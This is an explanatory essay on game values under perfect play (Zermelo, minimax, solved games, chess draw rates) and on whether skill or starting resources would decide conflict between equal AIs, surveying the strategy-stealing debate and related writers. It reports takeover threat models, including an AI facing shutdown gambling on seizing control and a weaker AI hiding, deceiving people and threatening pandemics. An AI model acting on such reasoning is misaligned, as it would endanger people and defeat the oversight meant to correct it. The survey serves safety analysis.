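# Game outcomes under near-perfect play by equally strong AIs, and what they show about conflict

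## What the value of a game is, and what changes when both players are strong

The value of a game is the result when both sides play perfectly: a win for one of them, a draw, or, in games with dice or cards, an average payoff. Checkers, for example, is a draw when neither side makes a mistake, and chess programs far stronger than any human draw most of their games against each other from balanced openings. The idea comes from the mathematics of board games, but it also bears on conflict between advanced AIs. If two AI systems, equal to each other and far more capable than people, came into conflict, would skill still decide who came out ahead, or would the structure of the contest (its rules, starting position, resources and luck)? Answering this requires some game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It also requires distinguishing between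 being equally strong and being near-perfect, which are easy to confuse.

### Working back from the end

One can draw a game like tic-tac-toe as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch leading to a new position, and the branches stop where the game is over. Here is a position late in a game, with X to move and the three empty squares numbered:

| X | 2 | O |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
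| 4 | O | X |
| 7 | X | O |

O threatens to complete a diagonal on square 7. X has three moves, O has two replies to each, and X then has at most one square left to fill, so the whole tree has six lines of play.

| X plays | How O's two replies turn out | Result if O replies well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | O on 7 wins for O; O on 4 leads to a draw | O wins |
| 4 | O on 7 wins for O; O on 2 lets X win | O wins |
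| 7 | O on 4 leads to a draw; O on 2 lets X win | Draw |

Backward induction means filling in such a tree from the bottom up. The finished boards already have results. One step higher, O picks the reply with the best result for O, which gives the last column. One step above that, X picks the best entry in that column, which is the draw on 7. So the position is worth a draw, whoever is playing, although two of the six lines end with X winning and two with O winning. Perfect play never gives away any of that value. For X, squares 2 and 4 are errors, and once X has taken 7, square 2 is an error for O.

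In a 1913 paper on chess, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether one could define the value of a position without psychological notions such as the "perfect player". Schwalbe and Walker translated the paper into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997). The theorem now named after Zermelo applies to two-player games with strictly opposed interests, finitely many positions, no chance and nothing hidden (game theorists call this last condition perfect information). In every position of such a game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

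Schwalbe and Walker point out that, contrary to textbook accounts, Zermelo did not use backward induction and cared more about how many moves a forced win takes. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, finds the original argument for the three-way split incomplete and credits the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár with proving it about fifteen years later. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show which of the three cases holds at the start of a chess game. Zermelo left that question open and remarked that with an exact answer "chess would of course lose the character of a game at all".

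### What it means to solve a game

Many games are too large to work out in full. Othello has around 10^28 possible positions, according to the estimate used in *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), so nobody can write out its whole game tree. Researchers therefore distinguish three levels of solution. They have ultra-weakly solved a game if they know the value of the starting position, even if the proof doesn't show how to play. They have weakly solved it if they also have a strategy that secures this value from the start and is practical to run on real computers. *Othello is Solved* does this for Othello and finds that the game is a draw, as checkers had already proved to be. A strong solution gives perfect play from every position, including those that arise only after a mistake.

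*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) describes how a computer finds a strong solution to nine men's morris, an old board game of placing and sliding stones. The method is the tic-tac-toe procedure, adapted to a game tree that has loops because players can slide stones back and forth forever. The program starts from finished positions and works backward. It marks a position as a win once it finds a move that leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as a loss once it finds that every move leaves the opponent in a won one. When no more positions can be marked, the remaining ones are draws. The standard game is a draw, while its relative Morabaraba, which has a different board and twelve stones a side, is a win for the first player. Both calculations assume perfect play by both sides, so the difference in results comes entirely from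 the rules.

A position's value doesn't show how hard it is to play. Gévay and Danner note that many drawn positions leave one player a single small mistake away from losing. A program that uses only the strong solution treats all draws alike, so it drifts into uncomfortable ones and draws many games even against novices. Perfect play guarantees a player the game's value but nothing better. To beat a weaker opponent reliably, a player also has to steer towards positions where that opponent will go wrong, and Gévay and Danner built a second algorithm to do this. It gives no advantage against another perfect player.

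### Chance and hidden choices

Backward induction doesn't work when players choose simultaneously, because neither knows what position they are responding to. John von Neumann dealt with this case in 1928. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* has a good small example, given here with specific stakes. Alice and Bob each secretly pick red or blue. If the colours match, Bob pays Alice 4. If Alice picks red and Bob picks blue, Alice pays Bob 6. If Alice picks blue and Bob picks red, she pays him 2. The game looks fair because Alice wins 4 in each of two outcomes and loses a total of 8 across the other two.

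If Alice always picks the same colour, Bob will notice and pick the other. So she should randomise, picking red three times in eight. When Bob picks red, her average gain is then 3/8 × 4 − 5/8 × 2, which is a quarter. When Bob picks blue, it is 5/8 × 4 − 3/8 × 6, also a quarter. Bob can't push her average below that, but he can stop her from getting more by picking red five times in eight. The value of the game is therefore a quarter per round to Alice, which means the game favours her.

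A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random with set probabilities. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a value, like Alice's quarter, for every two-player game that is finite and zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. This value is both the most that one player can guarantee on average and the least to which the other can hold that player, and each has a mixed strategy that achieves it. According to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the French mathematician Émile Borel had earlier suspected that some games might have no value even when players randomise. The two optimal strategies together form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, and *The Minimax Theorem* (Daskalakis, 2017) states von Neumann's result in that form. The theorem also covers longer games with dice or hidden cards, because one can list every complete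 plan each player could follow and work out the average result for each pair of plans.

Unlike in chess, the value here is an average, and single results scatter around it. When Alice and Bob both play optimally, Alice wins only 30 rounds in every 64, but she still comes out ahead in the long run because her average win is larger than her average loss. Who profits over a thousand rounds depends mostly on who has Alice's seat, even though luck decides each round.

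### Equal strength and near-perfect play

Chess organisations measure strength on a scale that Arpad Elo introduced in the late 1950s, on which 1500 is about average and 2500 is world class. A player's expected score depends only on the difference in ratings. With a win worth one point and a draw half a point, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), a formula that Glickman (2025) takes as a starting point in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*. A lead of 50 points gives 0.57, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and equal ratings give exactly one half. Lichess' *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games* observes that the formula leaves out draws, so an expected score of one half could mean that every game is drawn or that wins and losses are evenly split. Ratings also don't measure absolute quality, since they come entirely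 from results against other rated players. If players improve across the board, their results can start to look like those of stronger players while their ratings stay the same, a point that *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) makes about a recent rise of some four percentage points in the draw rate of classical chess.

Two players are equally strong if each expects to score 50% against the other when they take every role equally often. This fixes only their average score. When two players move at random from the tic-tac-toe position above, X and O each win a third of the games and the rest are draws. When both play perfectly, every game is a draw. If each player moves at random on one turn in ten and otherwise finds the right move, about 89% of games are draws. With one random turn in a hundred, about 99% are. The players are equally strong and average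 50% in every case, so the change in results comes entirely from the error rate.

Equally strong players don't always draw more often as they improve. Their results converge on the game's value, whether that is a draw or a win for one side. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win by opening in the centre column. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, had a deliberately weak program play both sides from that opening 290 times, and the first player won 63% of the games. If both players were perfect, the first player would win every game. If the players swap seats after every game, each scores 50% overall, whether the pair is weak or perfect, but in a contest that happens only once, the player who moves second never gets a turn to move first.

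The value of chess is unknown, but the available data show that evenly matched players draw more often as they get stronger. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) describes draws as rare at low ratings. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) fitted a model to nearly 25,000 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. In that model, two equal players of average ability draw about 24% of their games. By Lichess' figures, two grandmasters rated 2600 draw around 60% of their games, and two rated 2750 around 67%. The draw rate rises most steeply in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for a move and may consult chess programs. There, Glickman's fitted draw probability rises from 42% for two players rated 1500 to 95% for two rated 2500. Top programs also draw about 95% of their games against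 each other, according to *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026).

Fewer errors explain much of this rise but probably not all of it, because human professionals often want a draw. ChessBase (2017) counted 78,468 games in which both players were rated above 2600. It found that 53% were drawn and attributed this partly to safe play at the top. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* likewise links a lower draw rate in recent elite games to the 2026 Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth much more than a draw.

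Programs have no such motives, so self-play is a cleaner test. Flick and colleagues set Stockfish, a leading chess program, to play itself at three reduced strengths. Draws rose from 1.1% at the weakest setting to 12.8% and then 16.2%. When they repeated the experiment on a different computer with rewritten software, the figures were 18.8%, 12.7% and 24.2%, so draws no longer rose steadily with strength. At reduced strength, Stockfish errs by picking weaker moves partly at random, and it may handle long endgames oddly. The broad trend from average players to the strongest does not depend on this experiment, but a modest gain in strength need not bring more draws.

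White moves first, and Lichess finds that this is worth about 35 rating points, or an expected score of 55% between equals. In Glickman's US Open model, White wins 54.5% of the decisive games between two average players. In ChessBase's elite games, the share is close to 62%. A plausible explanation is that as blunders get rarer, the side favoured by the starting position wins more of the decisive games. This is not well established, because the two figures come from different populations, and the estimated rise with strength within the US Open data is only about one percentage point.

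### What can decide a contest between equals

Four things can account for a game's result. The first is the value of the starting position, which depends on the rules, who moves first and what each side starts with. The second is error, which is the only way the result can differ from the value in a two-player game without chance or hidden information. The third is chance, which can come from dice or from the randomising that hidden choices require. The fourth is the influence of additional players, since in a game with more than two, one player can decide which of the others wins, a case that neither Zermelo's theorem nor von Neumann's covers.

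When two players are equally strong, each can expect its mistakes to do about as much damage as the other's, but mistakes can still decide any one contest. Near-perfect play removes them, so the outcome depends on the starting position, chance and third parties. Two equally superhuman AIs may not play near-perfectly, because "superhuman" only means better than people. They could beat every human at some contest and still play it badly by the standard of perfect play, particularly if the contest is far more complicated than chess. The outcome between them would then still depend on who blundered, and knowing the value of the starting position would be of limited help in predicting it.

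Both theorems also assume that the players' interests are strictly opposed. Board games are designed this way, so two chess players cannot both lose. In a war, however, both sides can lose, and when fighting would leave both worse off, they have a reason to look for a way to avoid it.

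## The view that equal skill cancels out and resources or rules decide

One view is that the starting position, resources and rules would decide a conflict between equally capable AIs, as they decide a perfectly played board game. On this view, they would also decide a conflict between an AI and people who had equally capable AIs working for them.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* makes the case with an analogy about money. A hedge fund with a million dollars loses $100,000 to a rival by mistake, and its managers fear that the rival will grow faster until it holds nearly everything. So they split their remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 and invest each one the way the rival does. All ten funds then have the same expected return, so the original owners can expect to keep 90% of the total, however clever the rival's method is. The owners keep that share only if the growth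 rates are equal. If the rival tripled its money every year while the owners only doubled theirs, it would overtake a ninefold lead in six years and a 99-fold lead in twelve.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to the future as a whole. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals people don't share, controls the other 1%. Christiano's premise is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a counterpart that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence.

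Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Money and computers are flexible, unlike a warehouse full of paperclips. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that only wants paperclips, the standard example of an unaligned AI, already knows.

If the premise holds, the humans can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans together should expect to keep 99% of all influence. Each side's expected share of future influence would then match its share of resources. Christiano takes this step from Jessica Taylor's work on coalitions.

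Most ways of gathering resources look easy to copy. An AI that works for people can run the same business as one that doesn't, and give the profits to those people. Some strategies depend on a group's size, such as preferring to work with people who share one's values, but a majority can use those at least as well as a minority can. Christiano also thinks that our actions barely affect how much there is to divide. Colonising space a few decades sooner would make little difference on astronomical time scales, and groups with different goals should eventually find agreements that waste little. The groups would then mostly be competing over who gets how much, which makes their interests almost as strictly opposed as those of players in a board game.

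The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof that in many board games the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a critique on the Alignment Forum, points out that this theorem basically never applies to the situations in which people cite it. The theorem is about two players who take turns and have the same moves available, whereas the world has many actors who move at once and differ in what they can do. It also proves that a good strategy exists but doesn't show what it is. According to the critique, Taylor's results are too narrow to support the general claim, and strategy-stealing should be kept only as a source of intuitions.

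One of those intuitions does support Christiano. In StarCraft, a complicated video game about building an economy and an army, players generally expect whoever has the higher income to win in the long run. Nobody needs to steal a strategy if a conflict depends on one resource and everyone can see how to gather it.

An AI working for people would find its plans with whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its own, so nobody would need to watch the unaligned AI and imitate it. Christiano explained this to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned the idea at length in the comments. The assumption therefore holds only if humans and their AIs are as good at planning as the unaligned AI, and the plans they find work as well for them as they would for it. Some objections deny the first condition and some the second.

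### Objections that deny equal skill

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is the first, which is that people may learn to build very capable AIs without learning to align them (make them pursue what their users want). If every capable AI wanted paperclips, for example, building one would only help people who also wanted paperclips. He answers that researchers have to solve this problem, and he uses the assumption to set the standard. Aligned AI would be good enough if the people who relied on it could keep pace with an unaligned AI.

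Two more of the eleven concern organisation. The first is that effective institutions may be easier to build around some goals than others, so that society drifts towards whatever short-term measures large groups pursue best. Christiano worries less about this because he thinks institutions are still much weaker than the people in them. The second is that unaligned AIs might cooperate better than humans. If they can write down exactly what they want, they can agree on a compromise goal and pursue it together, while people have to share power through slower forms of government. He expects the damage to be limited, since people who want flexible influence already have reasonable ways of coordinating.

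Dai objects that the people an aligned AI serves may prevent it from using a subtle strategy. They will want it to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it or shut it down. But people make mistakes, and they may fail to understand a complicated plan that an unaligned AI would just carry out. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A human may know that the program is getting into better positions and still be unable to stop it without handing every move to another program.

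Christiano replied that he had in mind a request closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to a narrow instruction such as starting a car company. The AI would then judge which resources were worth having, using everything an unaligned AI would know. Dai suspected him of relying on narrow instructions to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were steps in training that nobody would deploy as they were. The two didn't reach agreement. Under Christiano's proposal, people wouldn't need to understand a plan before their AI could use it, but they would need to be able to trust plans they can't check, so the argument again depends on alignment.

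*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* explains that understanding a plan and being able to carry it out are separate requirements. A person could know exactly how the Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves and still be unable to do the search. More detailed knowledge can make up for a lack of ability. A fund without good machine-learning engineers gains little from hearing that its rival has trained a model on market data, but with the rival's source code and data it could run the same model.

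In a comment on *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with Christiano that humans with aligned AIs could expect to end up with half of the future if they started with half of all resources and any good strategy were open to both sides. But he judged the assumption that both sides could use the same strategies "more-or-less totally false", because humans would quarrel among themselves, obey laws and taboos that an unaligned AI could ignore, and slow their own AIs down with safety measures. An unaligned AI could also start pandemics or food shortages that would hurt humans far more than the AI.

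Byrnes acknowledged that most of these points were already in Christiano's post, and the two differ mainly over how much the points matter together. Christiano calls the assumption a good enough approximation to act on while looking for cases where it fails, though he agrees it isn't strictly true. He adds that a large human majority wouldn't have to copy a dangerous minority, because the majority could stop the minority. Neither of them estimates how much of the future would be lost through these failures in total, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

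Quarrels, slow government and human supervision matter less when the contest is between two AIs. They would still matter if one AI had to wait for human approval and the other didn't. The two wouldn't then be equally strong, even with identical abilities, just as two identical chess programs aren't equally strong when one has less time per move.

### Objections that equal skill is not enough

Byrnes's remark about pandemics is a different kind of objection. A human group that planned as well as the AI could still be unable to use the AI's strategy, because people need food and air. Seven of Christiano's eleven failures are of this kind.

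| Source of the advantage | Why humans can't copy it | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Humans have to stay alive, so an AI can threaten them with an engineered plague | Machines depend on complex infrastructure, which may be just as vulnerable |
| Manipulation | If an AI does whatever Paul wants, an enemy only has to change what Paul wants | People could restrict their contact with others, but may not accept the cost |
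| Persuasion | A simple ideology may win converts more easily than subtle values | This is a serious concern, and it arises even before AI is powerful |
| Changing generations | People can't make their descendants keep their values | Later generations may be wiser, and handing over to them may become optional |
| Threats | The holders of 1% can threaten to destroy the world unless they get half | He has no firm view, but it could be a big problem |
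| Recklessness | Those who don't mind destroying the world can take risks that others can't | Destroying it on purpose is easier than by accident, so this adds little |
| Saving | An AI can devote everything to the long run, while people also want to live well now | This is a one-time gain, and a majority could tax some of it back |

Finally, Christiano considers that civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations. He finds this too strange to analyse with confidence, but he sees no obvious way it breaks the assumption.

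These advantages differ greatly in size. Suppose the AI puts its whole 1% into influencing the future, and humans put in only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then has 1 part in 10.9, or about 9%, of the total influence. A successful threat would take the AI from 1% to 50%. Better planning may not help humans against a threat, because the threat's success depends on how much each side is willing to lose.

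Recklessness can come from a bad position as well as from unusual values. According to *ai offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that expects its developers to shut it down or delete it has a reason to gamble on even a small chance of taking over. Its opponents have much more to lose and so have no reason to take the same gamble. The same would hold between two AIs if one expected to be replaced within months.

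The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can goodness compete?*, asks what would be left of the problem if researchers had solved alignment. He separates work from the values that direct it. For example, parents who hire a security guard don't do the guarding themselves, but the guard's work still serves what they care about. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be uncompetitive with AI labour, but human values might still compete if equally good AIs worked for them. Assuming equal skill, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser could do exactly the same things until the end, when one would use its resources to create happiness and the other to make paperclips.

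Competition between them could still hurt both. Carlsmith's example is a race to colonise the universe in which each side burns resources to get ahead. A standard economic model of contests illustrates the waste. Two sides hold 50 units each and compete for another 100, which they split in proportion to what they burn. A side that burns b units while its rival burns c ends up with 50 − b + 100b/(b + c). When each side responds as well as it can to the other, both burn 25. They split the prize evenly and finish with 75 each, but they could have had 100 each by agreeing to split it at the start. Equal skill cancels out in this race, and the loss comes from the structure of the contest. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because everyone involved would prefer an agreement.

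He is more worried about what he calls locust-like values, the desire to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and neither would anyone who wanted it for something good. If burning galaxies wins the race, only the locust can use the winning strategy without destroying what it was competing for. An agreement doesn't help, since the locust already likes the outcome the others want to avoid.

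Less exotic values could have a similar effect. An AI that is willing to lie has options that an honest one lacks. An AI that doesn't care whether its successors share its values doesn't have to spend resources making sure they do.

How much this matters depends partly on physics. If a small force can hold a galaxy against a much larger one, getting there slightly later means losing only the galaxies that the locusts reach first. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and concluded that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith has heard similar confidence from others and is surprised by it. Nobody has evidence about war between galaxies, so the 80% is a guess. Carlsmith's argument shows that equal planning ability doesn't guarantee equal results, but not that locust-like AIs are likely to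 exist.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model of bargaining between humans and AIs in which a less extreme difference in values is enough. As long as the AIs need human cooperation, competition among them raises the share of resources that humans receive. But if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, a single AI that starts with some resources and whose alignment is below a certain threshold is enough to push the human share down to a level that leaves people no better off than their baseline, or lower. Such an AI can grow faster than the rest by giving less away, even if it is no better at planning.

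Carlsmith proposes restricting competition, for example by banning the creation of agents with locust-like values or by limiting how fast anyone may expand. He finds this frightening too, because an authority strong enough to enforce such limits could become a tyranny or stop all progress. In game terms, he wants to change the rules because he doesn't trust what equal players would do under the current ones.

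### Humans with AI tools of their own

In Christiano's account, humans need an aligned AI that can plan for them. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, think people could keep doing the long-term planning themselves. A human can't beat a chess program without help, but in a real conflict people would use every tool they had, including AI. The relevant comparison is therefore between an AI with long-term goals and humans assisted by AIs with short-term goals. Barak and Edelman use "short-term goals" to mean producing work that people can judge on its merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design.

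Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the executive can understand and later check. An AI chief executive might choose a plan like a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. People would have to follow such a plan blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that people would lose much by refusing, because the real world is chaotic and, beyond some point in the future, even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using simple rules.

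This amounts to a skill ceiling, a level beyond which better play no longer improves results. If human leaders are already near it, a superhuman planner would gain little from its extra ability. Both sides would have similar tools for everything else, so the outcome would depend on resources, most of which humans hold at the start. Barak's later *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) includes the thesis that "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence", one of several that he deliberately states without hedges.

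Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance exam scores as evidence that intelligence matters less for long-term decisions. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4, yet the executives earned about three times as much. This is weak evidence for a ceiling on how much intelligence helps with such decisions. Pay is a poor measure of how well someone plans, and the figures only compare people with other people, so they can't show how much a planner far beyond the human range would gain.

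## The view that real conflict keeps rewarding skill

Some people think no person or machine is close to the skill ceiling for long-term planning, though Barak and Edelman place it not far above good human leaders. Those who see a higher ceiling think the physical world offers so many possible actions that a better planner keeps finding better ones, and that even a small lead in ability could decide a conflict. On this view, two AIs would rarely be exactly equal and wouldn't stay equal for long, so the structure of the contest would seldom decide the outcome by itself.

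### More moves, more room for skill

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal, an amateur chess player, described how to beat Stockfish when it starts without its queen. The blogger concluded that a large enough advantage in resources defeats any level of skill, and that humanity might have such an advantage over a rogue AI caught early.

One reader objected that chess is too small a game to support this. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that anyone can draw against any AI, even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Chess has more positions, so extra intelligence keeps helping for longer. The physical universe has vastly more than chess, and the reader compared people acting in it to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess who keeps forgetting half the rules. Another reader concluded that in real life "even a small intelligence advantage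 is probably decisive".

As evidence, the first reader noted that the Chinese government has far more money than OpenAI but couldn't beat it at making language models. A third reader replied that China hadn't spent all that money on language models, so the example doesn't show skill beating resources.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a comment on *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* He thinks weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in more complicated and less well understood domains. A superintelligence couldn't beat a short computer program at tic-tac-toe, but present-day Russia could easily conquer the world of the eleventh century. He places chess most of the way towards tic-tac-toe on this scale. Another commenter replied that Russia would bring its whole economy to that war, whereas two hundred people with only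 modern knowledge might not get far.

*Rich domain* defines the term more exactly. A domain is rich relative to a mind if its possibilities are too many and too irregular for that mind to search for all the best strategies, and if nothing known about the domain rules out surprising ways of reaching a goal. The abstract game of tic-tac-toe fails both tests, but a game played in the real world may not. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a perfect player can only draw against a competent human, unless it can get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the human in the face. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists similar tactics for chess, including bribing the referees, drugging the opponent and switching pieces when nobody is looking.

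In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that superior intelligence lets a player win with fewer resources. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would probably beat most people after giving up a rook, and he could give up more pieces against weaker players. They also define relative efficiency, a standard lower than perfection. Carlsen is efficient relative to an ordinary player because that player can't predict any of the ways his moves fall short. If a move looks like a blunder, the ordinary player should suspect a trap. Carlsen isn't efficient relative to Stockfish, which can detect his mistakes.

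Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent must be much more capable than you to be efficient relative to you, and that one only moderately better will sometimes make blunders you correctly recognise. Two nearly equal AIs wouldn't be efficient relative to each other, so each could hope to exploit the other's errors. Their account explains why people would lose to a far more capable AI, but it doesn't establish how much a small lead in ability would help.

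### How small leads could add up

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small leads are worth a lot. The essay responds to critics such as the technologist Ramez Naam, who holds that many problems become so much harder as they grow that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains. In Naam's example, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

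Gwern also thinks the critics overlook how often an approximate answer is good enough. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and solving it exactly can take an enormous amount of computing. But by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

In a conflict, as in other competitions, small differences in performance can bring large rewards. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that cuts its costs by 1 or 2% gains a major advantage if its profit margin is only a few percent.

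Small advantages can also accumulate. Gwern takes Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 and the 3358 of Komodo, the top chess program in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94%, which becomes a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. This treats the expected score as a chance of winning and so leaves out draws. A lead of 476 points is also far from small. The same calculation for smaller leads shows how much depends on the length of the contest:

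| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 98% |
| 57% (a lead of 50 points) | 63% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 94% (Komodo against Carlsen) | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each chess game starts from an even position, but in business or war the winner of one round usually starts the next with more resources. Gwern compares this to compound interest. How quickly the advantage grows depends on how often the gains come. If one side's resources grow by an extra 1% every year, they double relative to the other side's in about 70 years, or in about 70 weeks if the extra 1% comes every week.

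Errors can also accumulate. A commenter on *Why do people think intelligence will be easy?* observes that someone whose predictions were right only 99% of the time would struggle with long tasks. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A planner who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, and one who gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 90%. Improving to 99.99% raises the success rate to 99%, which is near the maximum. But in a plan with 1,000 steps, that same improvement raises it from 37% to 90%. Longer plans therefore leave more room for skill to improve results, provided that mistakes are hard to repair.

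### Luck, head starts and chaos

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues the opposite in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. Even a weak chess player can beat a superintelligence that has only a king and pawns. Hoel accepts that a superintelligence would win at StarCraft from an equal start, but thinks great human players could probably beat it consistently if it started 30 seconds late. Thinking a hundred times faster wouldn't help it much, because its side of the game wouldn't run any faster.

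Hoel thinks intelligence often matters less as strategy games get more complex, because small disturbances grow, information gets scarcer, and numbers and positions count for more. He imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent has to defeat all of humanity. This is like starting StarCraft with one worker when the opponent's bases already cover the map, and no strategy wins consistently from that position.

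The 30-second figure is a guess, since Hoel reports no experiment. An intelligent agent might also avoid playing Conquer the World in this form. In the discussion of titotal's experiment, one reader pointed out that a smarter side with fewer resources would hide, form alliances, deceive people and gather strength before fighting openly. One of Hoel's readers thought people might hand their decisions over to AI.

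These replies are weaker when both sides are AIs, because both would know the same tricks. If a head start of 30 seconds can outweigh a huge gap in skill, a much shorter one could outweigh a small gap. Hoel's argument therefore gives more support to the view that starting conditions decide the outcome when the two sides are close in ability.

Others argue from the limits of prediction. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes versions of this argument to Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016). Heninger and Johnson develop it using chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They note that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Their main example is the weather, where detailed simulations become useless after about ten days.

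Pinball shows how little a better forecaster gains. According to a figure quoted in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's disks. A player who knows the position to within a thousandth of the table's width loses track of the ball after four or five hits. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely lets the player follow the ball for only about four more. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) therefore treats pinball as a third kind of task, in which nobody can plan far ahead, however intelligent they are. Its examples of the other two kinds are tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, and chess, where machines have far surpassed them.

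People can control things they can't predict. Good pinball players keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table, and builders make houses that stand up to any likely weather. This weakens the argument, which is strongest if, as *Limits of the Technological Singularity* maintains, thinking is mainly useful for prediction. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument would also show that humans can't plan. To avoid that conclusion, its supporters have to claim that people have already found most of the regularities in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the progress they still expect.

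Control is harder when someone resists. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* noted that opponents who react quickly can cancel out a small push even if they are much less intelligent than whoever made it. They can also make themselves very hard to predict by basing their choices on random numbers. Two equal AIs could use both tactics against each other, so a lead in foresight may help less in a conflict than in engineering.

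Extra intelligence would probably still be worth something in a chaotic conflict, a point on which AI Impacts partly disagrees with Barak and Edelman. When detailed forecasts fail, people fall back on rules of thumb, but the best rules are hard to find. Chaos reduces the benefit of each extra bit of intelligence but doesn't necessarily remove it.

Existing AI systems that are superhuman at one task give mixed evidence. Ted Sanders's *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess in less than a day. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and it still lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. Sanders expects a general superintelligence to do familiar things better, within the same laws of physics, instead of finding secret shortcuts.

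A commenter replied that Go looks different, because Go programs play openings that experts used to consider bad and people have since adopted them. If tic-tac-toe has nothing left to discover, chess has a little and Go has more, the real world may have far more still. The commenter also mentioned that people have beaten top Go programs by copying the style of another program trained to exploit them. The top programs were much stronger overall, but they had weaknesses that a weaker player could use once somebody had found them.

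### From many moves to decisive leads

A large number of possible actions doesn't by itself mean the skill ceiling is high. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With two piles of a million counters each, the first player has two million possible opening moves. The second player can still win every time by removing the same number from the other pile, a strategy simple enough for a child to follow.

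*Counting arguments and AI* criticises a similar inference by van Rooij and coauthors, who argued in 2024 that AI can't feasibly learn human-like intelligence from data. Part of their case was that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. But nearly all of these are nonsense and the rest resemble one another, so the number is weak evidence of how hard conversation is to learn. One of titotal's readers made the related point that any very good action usually has many similar alternatives, and that only plans with a wide margin for error are practical.

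The argument therefore also requires that much better actions exist and are hard to find. The history of technology makes this very plausible for people today. It is less certain for AIs far more capable than people, because they may already have found most of the actions that matter in a particular conflict.

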